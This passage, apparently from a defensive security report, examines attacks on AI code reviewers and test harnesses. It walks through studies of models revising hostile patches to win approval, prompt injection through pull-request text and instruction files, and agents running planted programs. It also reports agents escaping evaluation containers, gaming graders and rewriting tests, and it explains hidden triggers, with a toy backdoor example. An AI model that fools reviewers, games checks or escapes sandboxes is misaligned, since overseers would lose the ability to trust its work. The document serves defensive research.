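| `/site/public_old/a.txt` | The same | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
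| `/site/public/link.txt` | `/site/private/b.txt` | Allows | Allows | Refuses |

The security property is that every file the server opens lies inside the folder. The boundary check establishes only that the path for each request lies inside it. These are equivalent when the path and the file are in the same place, but a symbolic link inside the folder can point to a file outside it.

The reviewer's tests were sound, but they all passed because they covered only path strings. Exposing the flaw required a test with a folder that contained a link to a file outside it. Testing more path strings would not have helped.

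Some servers follow links deliberately, so this behaviour isn't always a flaw. It counted as one here because the exploit failed against the developers' historical fix.

Other successful attacks followed a similar pattern. The second and third cases in this table come from a version of the experiment in which the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer.

| Program | What the attacker repaired | What remained |
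|---|---|---|
| glob-parent, which processes file patterns | Replaced a slow text-matching rule with explicit scans | The scans repeat so often that doubling the input still roughly quadruples the time |
| collection, a JavaScript package | Blocked a dangerous key in one branch | Another branch still writes using the dangerous key |
| SEOmatic, a plugin for the Craft website system | Restored missing imports and strengthened the cleaning of a path | The code adds a host name that the user controls after the cleaning |

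In each case, the reviewer could confirm a real improvement. In glob-parent, it checked that the slow rule was gone but didn't measure the running time of its replacement. In collection, the attacker said a recursive call protected the second branch. The call checked keys, but not the key the code then used for writing. The reviewer accepted the explanation without tracing which key each step handled.

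### How feedback and wider access help the attacker

Gong and colleagues repeated the attack on Sonnet 5 with different amounts of feedback, and then with different things for the attacker to edit.

| Feedback the attacker receives | What the attacker can change | Successes out of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Code | 19 (11.9%) |
| Verdict and location of the problem | Code | 25 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | Code | 33 (20.8%) |
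| Verdict, location and explanation | Code and replies | 36 (22.6%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | Code, title and description | 41 (25.8%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | All of these | 70 (44.0%) |

The increase from 19 to 33 successes is statistically significant, but neither of the two steps between feedback levels is significant on its own. Full feedback kept all 19 successes and added 14.

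Editing the description or replying to the reviewer added little on its own, and neither gain was significant. Together they more than doubled the number of successes. The collection case suggests that this is because a partial repair lets the attacker point to something true, and the text can then cover the missing part.

A patch's author normally controls all three, so 44.0% is a better guide than 20.8% to what a determined attacker could achieve against this reviewer. The lower figure isolates the effect of changing the code. The researchers didn't report the combined attack against GPT-5.5.

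Results for individual vulnerabilities varied a lot between runs. The attacker with full access failed on 13 of the 33 vulnerabilities where the code-only attacker had succeeded. Across the two runs, at least one attack succeeded on 83 of the 159 vulnerabilities, or 52%. Someone who can open a new pull request after a failure, perhaps from another account, may therefore succeed more often than the attacker did in either run alone.

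The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. It started with a working exploit, and a revision that accidentally fixed the flaw didn't use up a round. The researchers told the attacker that this was research on repositories they owned, and started a fresh session whenever it refused to take part. GPT-5.5 usually refused the role in early trials, which is partly why the researchers chose Sonnet 5 as the main attacker. On the other hand, all the vulnerabilities were public, and the reviewers may have remembered some of them from training.

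The success counts look reliable. For each of the 33 successes, a researcher examined the approved version and the historical fix without knowing which was which. Excluding two uncertain cases, 61 of the 64 judgements matched the results of running the exploits. Newer models may reject more of these patches, but in a trial of defences the later Claude Fable 5.1 still failed to stop 15 of the 33 attacks.

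### Whether reviewers should explain less

Because explanations help attackers, Gong and colleagues recommend that reviewers give full feedback on ordinary problems but withhold the location and explanation once a security issue appears. But honest contributors need the same information. In SWE-Review, a study they cite, AI agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents fixed 8% when given only the verdict and 21% when also given an explanation.

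That is about 2.6 times as many successful repairs. Full feedback seems to help attackers by a similar factor if we exclude the patches that passed in the first round. If about ten passed then under either kind of feedback, revision succeeded on 9 of the remaining 149 with a verdict alone and on 23 with full feedback, also about 2.6 times as many.

The balance depends on how many rejected patches are hostile and how much damage a hostile patch would do. Suppose a project rejects 1,000 patches and one of them is hostile. At these rates, explanations would lead to about 130 more honest repairs and raise the hostile patch's chance of approval by about nine percentage points. A small project might accept that risk, while the maintainers of a widely used cryptography library might not.

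Withholding explanations also protects less than these figures suggest. Even when given only a verdict, the attacker succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities. If the project uses a commercial reviewer with a public prompt, the attacker can run a copy and read its explanations. And if a reviewer that normally gives detailed feedback suddenly stopped, the change would reveal that it had found a security problem.

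A project could instead send the full explanation to a maintainer, who decides how much to pass on. This keeps the information available for honest contributors but takes up a maintainer's time, which the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

Changing what the explanation asks for may be a better option, although the study didn't test it. The reviewer of the file server asked for a boundary check, and the attacker supplied one. The reviewer could instead have said that no request may return a file from outside the folder, and asked for tests covering neighbouring folders and symbolic links. An honest contributor would then know what a complete repair must achieve. The reviewer would also have to test that property in the next round, whoever wrote the patch, because a boundary check alone would no longer settle the objection.

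## Protecting the reviewer and the test run from the submitted code

A test with a symbolic link would have exposed the file server's flaw, but only if the patch could not change how the test ran or alter its result. If submitted material gains control over the AI reviewer or the test harness, an approval or passing tests are no longer evidence about the code.

A submitted patch can compromise its own review or testing in three ways. The reviewing model can follow text in the patch as an instruction. The agent can load its settings from the patch's copy of the project. The submitted code, which has to run to be tested, can interfere with the program that evaluates it. In each case a trust boundary fails, giving something a stranger wrote power that only the maintainers should have.

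### Text that the agent obeys

A language model receives the maintainer's instructions and the patch's description as one sequence of text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating the description as further instructions. Microsoft (2026) notes that AI review workflows commonly put user-controlled text into the prompt and then act on the model's output. So an attacker who controls that output may be able to do more than change the review's verdict.

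In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he calls Comment and Control. According to his account, carried in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), text in pull requests and issues led three agents to publish the host project's access keys. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The keys appeared in comments, logs or commits on GitHub, so the attacker needed no server to collect them.

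Anthropic's tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, so data was not kept separate from instructions. The project's secrets were also not isolated from text written by strangers, because the process that read the text could access the keys.

Copilot had three extra safeguards, and Guan got past all of them. Copilot hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, but other processes on the same machine still held them. It scanned commits for keys, but detected them only in their usual form. Its firewall restricted network traffic, but had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work.

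Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked one command that Guan had used, although another command could obtain the same information. Anthropic also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan's demonstrations show that the attack works, but not how often it succeeds.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for such weaknesses in 13,392 workflows that use AI. Their tool traces strangers' text into prompts and the model's output into later commands. It flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable after manual review. Issue text was a source in 429 cases and pull request text in only 50, so the danger came mostly from sorting bug reports rather than reviewing patches.

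Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions. This is weak protection because the model has to apply the warning while reading the text it warns about. Cleaning the text first may remove some attacks, but the model still has to read whatever is left.

### Settings loaded from the patch

Coding agents look for instruction files in a project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to follow its conventions. If the integration service has checked out the proposed version of the project, the agent reads the patch author's copy of these files. The model then receives the patch author's text as guidance from the project's owner before the review starts, whereas the same text in a pull request's description would reach it as a user message.

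*GitInject*, first published in June 2026, tests this on real infrastructure. For each run, its software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a working AI workflow, submits the hostile material, records the result and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attacks against five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and repeated each attack five times. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent.

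One attack targeted the reviewer's judgement. The patch added a module that compares secret tokens, and small timing differences in the comparison reveal how much of a guess is right. The patch also added an instruction file that placed this kind of check outside the review's scope. Claude followed the file and did not report the flaw, but it did report the flaw when the same patch came without the file.

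Excluding an attack that only runs up the project's bill, attacks through text in pull requests and issues succeeded in 4 of 30 combinations of model and attack. Attacks through instruction files succeeded in 14 of 18. Some attacks differed between the two groups, so the paired tests, which used the same payloads in both places, are better evidence. Isbarov and colleagues delivered the payloads from the 14 successes through the pull request's description instead, and 10 of them failed.

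Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested at the time, followed both. A better model may therefore help, but a project can't rely on it. The boundary that failed is the one between the maintainers' branch and unaccepted changes. The surrounding software has to enforce it, because once that software has loaded the file as the owner's, the model can't tell who wrote it.

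The two Claude attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, though five successes in five runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. The attacks also succeeded with all ten paraphrases of each instruction file.

Live testing revealed attacks that simulators missed. The researchers compared 69 attack attempts with the predictions of three simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them. Fourteen attempts worked on GitHub. One simulator missed ten of these and the other two missed all fourteen, mostly because they didn't reproduce the credentials that GitHub leaves on the machine. Simulation can also raise false alarms. One attack worked every time from the repository owner's account, but an outsider's pull request never started the workflow. A maintainer who wants to test a pipeline should therefore attack a disposable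 copy of it from an outside account.

Settings files can start programs as well as instruct a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Claude Code Action, which read a list of helper programs from the pull request's branch and started them. This let an attacker run any code on the machine. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw. Version 1.0.74 of the action fixes it by restoring that list and the `.claude` folder from the main project's branch before the agent starts. GitInject's attack used a different file, CLAUDE.md, so projects should also check where that file comes from.

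### Programs that the reviewer chooses to run

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, demonstrated another attack in a 2026 brief known as "Friendly Fire". Its researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a hostile program and material that made it look like part of the project's own security checks. Nothing in the library called the program. When the researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security, the agents ran the hostile program without asking the user.

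The failure was at the boundary between inspecting a stranger's code and running it. Both agents were in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands that look safe and refers only the doubtful ones to a person. The decision to run the code therefore rested on models judging material that the attacker had written.

The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5, although the researchers had designed it only for Sonnet 4.6. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, and Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't in the official library, but both ran the program anyway. The institute repeated the attack "numerous times" but gives no success rate.

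It recommends that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted material, and argues that sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) have had too many flaws to rely on. This rule would exclude the reviewers that best resisted false descriptions in the earlier experiments, because those reviewers could run the program. The demonstration doesn't fully support such a strict rule, since the attack did not break out of a sandbox, but it is strong evidence against reviewing a stranger's library on a machine that holds anything valuable. Even in a sandbox, a program that has taken over the agent's environment can change what the agent sees, which makes the agent's opinion of the library worthless.

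### Harnesses that report the wrong result

Test harnesses have produced wrong verdicts without any attacker. Wu and colleagues report an early case in which researchers used automated tools to repair the PHP interpreter, the program that runs scripts written in the PHP programming language. The set-up did not keep the program under test separate from its judge, because it used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. A patch that broke the interpreter could therefore also break the judging.

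*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three such repair tools. Because of errors in the evaluation set-up, most of the patches had been counted as passing tests for which they did not produce correct outputs.

A harness can also run the tests correctly but misread the results. SWE-bench's harness determines which tests passed by searching a text log. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that when a test's name and result were on different lines, the harness could record a descriptive message as the name. More than half of the tasks in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified had errors in their lists of tests. Fixing the log reader and the lists, without adding any tests, exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark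 had marked as passing.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness because the tested program can usually write to the log. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack on SWE-bench in which the patch adds a settings file that the test runner loads automatically. The file changes each test's reported outcome, even though the tests are correct and the patch leaves them untouched.

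Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents write 429 attacks on the grading of two coding benchmarks, and the original graders accepted 230 of them. Their system, SplitBench, was guaranteed to accept none, because they included a converted task only once it rejected every attack written for it. A separate trial, in which new attackers tried to beat the finished system, is the better test of their design.

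### Keeping the submitted code away from the judge

The steps below follow the order of a run, from fetching the patch to merging it. Their guarantees hold only as long as the isolation is not broken.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Take settings, tests and build scripts from the main branch | The patch cannot weaken an existing test or instruct the reviewer through a protected file | Flaws that the existing tests miss; settings files missing from the protected list |
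| Run without credentials or network access | Hijacked code finds no keys and has nowhere to send data | A wrong verdict |
| Start each run on a new machine and destroy it afterwards | Nothing left by one run can affect the next | Interference during a run; escape through a bug in the isolation |
| Judge the results outside the tested process | A false message that the tests passed has no effect | Right answers that don't come from the code under test |
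| Compare the results with a complete list of expected tests | A missing, skipped or crashed test cannot count as a pass | Weak tests |
| Give merge rights only to a separate step | A hijacked reviewer cannot merge a patch or skip the other checks | An approval that is honest but wrong |

It is hard to list every setting that needs protection. Removing every Markdown file from the patch's copy defeated GitInject's instruction files, but Gemini's tool also loads commands from another file type, and new releases keep adding more. Git's own settings also need protection. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records an agent's changes without relying on the repository's Git configuration, so that an ignore rule can't hide an edited file.

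Honest patches often include new or changed tests. A project can run these too, as long as it still requires the patch to pass the main branch's copy of the old tests. If the patch deliberately changes some behaviour, an old test may fail for good reason, and a maintainer has to approve the new expected result. Without this requirement to pass the old tests, even an honest author can distort the result. In 12 of the 18 cases where SplitBench and the original grader disagreed about the same files, an agent had rewritten tests to suit its code or added tests that didn't compile.

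Removing credentials is difficult for an AI reviewer because it needs a key to reach its model. GitHub withholds a project's secrets from outsiders' pull requests by default, but some projects choose a trigger that makes the secrets available again. SplitBench instead keeps the key in a separate relay, which by default forwards only requests to the model. If tests need downloaded libraries, these can be installed before any submitted code runs.

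Allowing access to even a few network destinations weakens this protection. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network controls through flaws in a package mirror (a local store of software) that they were allowed to use.

GitInject's trial of defences shows that protecting credentials does little to safeguard the reviewer's verdict. Four of the nine attacks in the trial tried to make the reviewer miss a flaw.

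| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Attacks on judgement that still worked (of 4) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't store GitHub's access token on the machine | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All three of these | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 | 4 |
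| Review only trusted authors' patches | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The change to token storage takes one line and did not reduce usefulness, so every project should make it. Only the trusted-author rule stopped all nine attacks, but it did so by excluding outsiders' patches from review, and those are the patches that most need checking.

A new machine for each patch may not be enough if several tests share it. In one benchmark task, the tests run a program's Python version and then its compiled C version, and the Python version can replace the C version before it runs. SplitBench prevents this by starting each group of tests from a fresh copy. *sudo L7* also stops any processes that the agent left running before grading begins. Neither measure protects against a flaw in the isolation. In the July incident, agents used a public vulnerability in the Linux kernel to get out of a container, a lightweight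 form of isolation that shares the host's kernel. A fresh machine also doesn't protect against code that detects a test environment and runs harmlessly there.

Moving the checks outside the process that runs the submitted code takes more work, because most test frameworks run both together. Moving the whole test suite to a clean container isn't enough, because the submitted code still runs beside the checks. Houlamy and colleagues cite a study that moved the suite this way and then repeatedly strengthened the checks. The strongest attacker, which could read the checking code, still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

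SplitBench divides each test into a part that runs inside the sandbox and a judge that runs outside it. For the toy program, code inside the sandbox would call `show()` with each whole number from −4 to 4 and send the nine results to the judge. The judge would compare them with the right answers (three colours and six errors), which are kept outside the sandbox. A message that all tests had passed would count as a malformed answer and fail.

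The judge also needs protection from the data it receives. One early SplitBench judge used a number supplied by the submitted code to set how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have crashed the host. The system now limits each judge's memory and accepts only short answers in a fixed format.

This design works best when the attacker can't predict the answers. In an open-source project the tests are usually public, and the right answer to a security test is often just a refusal. In one SplitBench task, the goal was to make a library reject certain dangerous values. An attacking agent left the library unfixed and replaced the code that called it with a function that recognised those values and reported a rejection. Fresh random inputs would not have stopped this, because the rule was simple enough to imitate. It is safer to test a program through the interface its users have, for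 instance by sending web requests to a running server from another machine. The attacker then has no helper code to replace inside the server's process.

The list of expected tests should come from the main branch and name every test. If the toy harness receives eight results instead of nine, it should report a failure rather than say that eight out of eight passed. In five of SplitBench's 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping each test's identifier, outcome and logs, so that somebody can later tell a skipped test or a log-reading error from a pass.

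A separate merge step should accept only a fixed set of verdicts, such as "approve" or "request changes", and should never run free text from the model as a command. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows, and in 419 of them, model output influenced by the attacker reached a later script. The merge step should also check that it is merging the exact version that passed, because an author can add another commit after approval.

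### A secure run can still approve a bad patch

In the trial against the finished SplitBench, attacking agents tried to pass 180 tasks without solving them. Some knew only the design, while others could read all the grading code except the hidden answers. They completed 307 attempts, of which 64 passed.

| Why the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The agent used answers that were already public | 12 |
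| The agent faked the behaviour being tested | 3 |
| The researchers made a mistake in converting the task | 2 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

The zero in the last row applies only to attacks on the way SplitBench reaches a verdict. The trial did not test the strength of SplitBench's isolation, because the researchers told the attackers not to try to escape from the container or attack the network components.

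The weak tests were in 34 of the 180 tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset, and the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. An agent passed by writing every number below ten million. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent only submitted a file, which the task allowed.

The toy patch from the start has the same problem. A harness could run the patch's four test calls on a sealed machine, judge every answer correctly, and still approve the patch, even though it lets `show(-1)` return the private label.

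## Looking for payloads that act only under hidden conditions

Trying every whole number from −4 to 4 would have exposed `show(-1)`. An attacker who expects that test can put the flaw outside its range:

```python
def show(i):
    if i == 730241:
        return LABELS[3]
    if not 0 <= i < PUBLIC:
        raise IndexError("no such label")
    return LABELS[i]
```

This version returns the three colours, rejects almost every other number, and returns the private label for 730241. The comparison with 730241 is the trigger, and the line below it is the payload. The program appears to work correctly to a tester who doesn't know the number.

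Ordinary programs also put sensitive actions behind conditions. *Difuzer* (2021), which introduces a tool for finding such code in Android apps, therefore defines a logic bomb in stages. A hidden sensitive operation is any sensitive action guarded by a condition. It is suspicious if it doesn't fit the app's purpose, as when a calculator, unlike a navigation app, looks up the user's location. A suspicious operation that is also malicious is a logic bomb. A tool can find guarded actions automatically, but deciding whether one fits the program's purpose takes some judgement.

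### What can act as a trigger

| Trigger | The toy program leaks when | To set it off, a tester must |
|---|---|---|
| Special input | `i` is 730241 | Find the number |
| Date | The clock shows a certain day | Change the clock |
| Machine or environment | The machine has a certain setting | Copy the users' set-up |
| Signs of testing | Nothing suggests that a test is running | Run the program as its users do |
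| Combination of changes | One patch moves a limit and another removes a check | Test the program with both patches merged |

Backdoors triggered by special inputs are common in practice. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) collects seven real backdoors, all of which respond to such an input. In a compromised version of the file server ProFTPD, a secret command gave the attacker full control of the machine. In vsFTPd, a username containing a smiley face did the same. Chen and colleagues get repair agents to write hidden branches that also respond to chosen strings.

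In SWEADV, Trad and colleagues made the payloads depend on an environment variable, which is a setting stored outside the program. The added code reads this variable and runs during normal use, but it does nothing harmful until somebody sets the variable.

*Difuzer* describes an app that hides its payload from analysis by checking whether it is running in an emulator, a simulated phone that analysts often use, and stopping if it is. An earlier scanner, TriggerScope, missed this trigger because it looked only for conditions on time, location and text messages.

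When a payload is split across several changes, it acts only after the project has merged every part. To test for this, *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) requires that the exploit work on the final program, fail on every version before the last harmful part is merged, and fail if any one part is left out. The program must still build and pass its tests without that part, because a broken program would also stop the exploit.

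### XZ Utils and Volkswagen

The XZ Utils backdoor combined several kinds of trigger. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is present on most Linux systems. The attacker contributed ordinary work for about two years before releasing two backdoored versions in early 2024. The SSH server, which handles remote logins, doesn't use liblzma itself, but several Linux distributions had added a feature to the server that loads the library.

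Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how much had to be true before the backdoor became active:

- **Source:** Most of the harmful code was in compressed files that looked like test data, although no test in the first backdoored version used them. The line that activated it appeared only in the release packages, not in the public repository.
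- **Build:** The machine had to run 64-bit Linux on an Intel-type processor, use a particular compiler and linker, and be building a Debian or RPM package.
- **Run:** The program had to start under the SSH server's usual path, with a language setting present and certain terminal and debugging settings absent. The backdoor also detected some debuggers.

Using the backdoor then required a message signed with the attacker's private key. A developer who built the library from the repository and ran its tests would have been testing a copy without the backdoor.

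Freund, a software developer, was investigating slow logins. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it, and a memory-checking tool reported errors. The delay came from code that searched tables of function names in memory before the payload could take effect. Freund had found a side effect of the backdoor without meeting the final condition for its payload to act.

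Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that ran the full emission controls only when it detected an official emissions test. In these tests, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so the steering wheel hardly moves. The software detected a test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

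Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference in 2014 by testing cars during ordinary driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the defeat device public in September 2015. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, because each one would have switched the controls on.

### The chance that random tests all miss

Suppose a random test has probability p of setting off the trigger. It misses with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is this product:

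(1 − p) × (1 − p) × … × (1 − p) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A trigger that responds to one input in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

| Chance per test | Number of tests | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (one 32-bit value) | 1 billion | 79% |
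| 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (one 64-bit value) | 10¹² | 99.999995% |

In the last row, 10¹² tests have about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding the trigger. Running them at a million a second would take about 12 days. At that rate, reaching an even chance would take roughly 400,000 years.

The toy trigger is much weaker, because a tester who tried every number from zero to a million at the same speed would find it in about a second. An attacker who can choose any 64-bit value and wants to defeat random testing will pick from a much larger range.

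### What a clean run says about the failure rate

If n tests all pass, the same formula puts a limit on the failure rate. Find the rate p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

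That rate applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. After 10¹² clean tests of the program with the 64-bit trigger, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures per trillion inputs. The limit is correct, since the true rate is far lower. But an attacker who knows the trigger value can make the program fail every time, so the rule doesn't protect a maintainer from them.

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar case. An attacking model, GLM 5.3, removed a line from xz that reset part of the program's state. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, ran all 22 of the project's tests and about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing, found no failures, and approved the change. Treated as independent random tests, the fuzzing rounds put the failure rate below 4 in a million, but the attacker's input still crashed the approved program.

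### Searching the new branches deliberately

Measuring code coverage is an easy way to improve on random testing. A coverage tool records which lines and branches the tests run. The nine tests from −4 to 4 never reach the toy payload, so the tool would list `return LABELS[3]` as untested. The maintainer can then ask what that line is for without knowing the number that triggers it.

A project can require tests that take every new branch in both directions, but those tests still don't cover every value. In the first toy fix, `show(0)` and `show(3)` together took both directions of the new check, yet `show(-1)` revealed the private label. Measuring coverage of the source code would not have found the XZ payload either, because the payload was in data files.

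Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps an input that reaches new code, makes small changes to it and tries again. Modern fuzzers can also split a comparison with a long value into comparisons of single bytes. A random search for a particular four-byte value has about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the fuzzer can detect when each byte is right, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses once it has found which part of the input to change.

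A test can trigger a well-made backdoor without revealing it, because the program doesn't crash. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore built an oracle that compares the program's behaviour on similar inputs. In their example, a backdoored version of `sudo`, a Linux tool for running commands with another user's rights, accepts a secret password. Most wrong passwords lead to an error message, while the secret one starts a command.

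ROSA first spends a minute collecting examples of normal behaviour. It then fuzzes the program for up to eight hours. For each new input, it finds the stored example that ran the most similar code and compares their system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. If the calls differ, ROSA raises an alert for a person to check.

ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 runs (87%). In all 24 failures, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor, so the comparison had nothing to detect. Successful runs took about an hour and a half on average. A person typically had to check seven alerts, at about two minutes each.

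ROSA never found the backdoor in a Belkin router's web server when it used the standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten runs when the starting inputs concentrated on web addresses. A maintainer who knows which inputs a patch handles can choose the fuzzer's starting inputs in the same way.

Only ten of the 17 backdoors were artificial, so this is better evidence than many laboratory tests provide. But ROSA would probably miss the toy payload, because returning a private label uses the same system calls as returning a public one. Detecting it requires an oracle that checks whether any result is "PRIVATE".

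Symbolic execution works out inputs instead of guessing them. The tool treats `i` as an unknown, follows each path through the program and collects the conditions along it. A program called a solver then looks for an example input that satisfies each path's conditions.

| Conditions on the path | Solver's example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i = 730241 | 730241 | "PRIVATE" |
| i ≠ 730241, and i < 0 or i ≥ 3 | −1 | Error |
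| i ≠ 730241 and 0 ≤ i < 3 | 0 | "red" |

A larger trigger value, such as a 64-bit one, would be just as easy to find. The difficulty is the number of paths through the program. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches in a row has 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion, and loops add more. Checking only the functions that a patch changes keeps the number of paths manageable, but may miss a condition elsewhere in the program.

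### Why a trigger value can stay hidden

A solver also struggles when the condition involves a cryptographic hash, a function that turns an input into a fixed-length fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an arbitrary input from it except by guessing.

*Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) describes how to hide a trigger value by storing only its hash in the program. The program hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. A solver can express this condition but can't feasibly find an input that meets it. The researchers also encrypted the guarded code with a key derived from the trigger value, so forcing the program into that branch produced nonsense. Their tool concealed the code behind 87 of 92 triggers in seven malware programs.

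The method works only when the condition requires an exact value. A condition such as "between the 11th and the 19th" matches several values, so it doesn't produce a single key. An exact value is also easy to recover if there are few candidates. For instance, a century has only 36,525 dates, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly.

The XZ Utils backdoor used a digital signature for a similar purpose. Anyone could read the public key in the program and use it to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key could make one. Kokkonis and colleagues left XZ out of their benchmark because no fuzzer could produce a valid signature in a reasonable time.

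In all these cases, the branch stays visible. A reviewer can see that the program compares something with an unexplained constant and then runs code that nobody can read. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that this could make malware easier to detect if their method is used carelessly. Login systems also compare hashes, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the code is malicious. But a maintainer, unlike a malware analyst, can demand readable source and reject the patch without finding the trigger.

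Automating that search for odd conditions is difficult. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, ran a scanner on more than 500,000 apps. They could reduce its false-positive rate to 0.3%, but only with trade-offs such as removing 90% of the sensitive functions it looked for. They consider such a scanner more useful for directing an analyst to suspicious code than for detecting logic bombs on its own.

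### How well AI reviewers find hidden payloads

AI reviewers can consider what code is for as well as how it is written, which should help them spot conditions that have no apparent reason to be there. The closest test of this is BinaryAudit, in which AI agents looked for backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) report that the best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The models raised false alarms on clean programs 28% of the time.

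If one program in 1,000 contained a backdoor, that false-alarm rate would produce about 280 false alarms for every real backdoor. Newer models may do better. A later ranking of 26 models in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* places Opus 4.6 second. Source code should also be easier to review than compiled code, which lacks most of the original names and structure.

One failure would also matter in source code analysis. The researchers had changed dnsmasq, a network server, to run any command that arrived in a certain field of a message. Opus 4.6 found the function and recognized that it ran commands, but attributed this to dnsmasq's normal script feature without checking where the command came from. An instruction to trace the source of every command might have prevented this mistake, though the researchers didn't test one.

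AI models have also had some success in detecting the XZ backdoor itself. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that summarises the differences between two compiled versions of a program and then judges the summaries. GPT-5 flagged the backdoored library from both its own summaries and GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini flagged it from GPT-5's summaries but called it harmless from its own. Since GPT-5 found enough evidence in those same summaries, GPT-5 mini must have misjudged them. However, the backdoor was already famous, so the models may have seen descriptions of it in training.

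### Attacks spread over several changes

The evidence on combinations of changes is better. Wang and colleagues built 208 attacks on ten real projects and presented each attack to six AI review systems in four ways.

| How the reviewer received the attack | Attacks detected, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|
| All in one pull request | 42–79% |
| Each part in its own pull request | 47–79% |
| The same, with 16 harmless pull requests mixed in | 34–66% |
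| Each part combined with a genuine change and a description that fits both | 29–69% |

Splitting an attack across pull requests didn't make it harder to detect. Detection rose slightly for most systems, perhaps because each extra pull request gave the reviewer another chance to notice something. Mixing the parts with legitimate work lowered detection, and lowered it much more when the reviewer had to judge everything at once. With 24 harmless pull requests added, three systems using Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 50–60% of attacks when reviewing one request at a time, but 16–22% when reviewing the whole set together.

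One attack weakened a website's "trust this browser" feature. It removed the password from the information used to recognise a browser and extended the time limit. Together, these changes let a stolen browser cookie keep working after the user reset the password. The reviewer described both changes accurately but took them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience.

Yang and colleagues tested newer reviewers on flaws in C and C++ libraries. An attacking agent received 50 to 199 real commits and had to spread a memory error across at least two of them. The researchers let the reviewer read and run the code and asked it to repair any flaw it found. They then ran the attacker's PoC on the repaired version.

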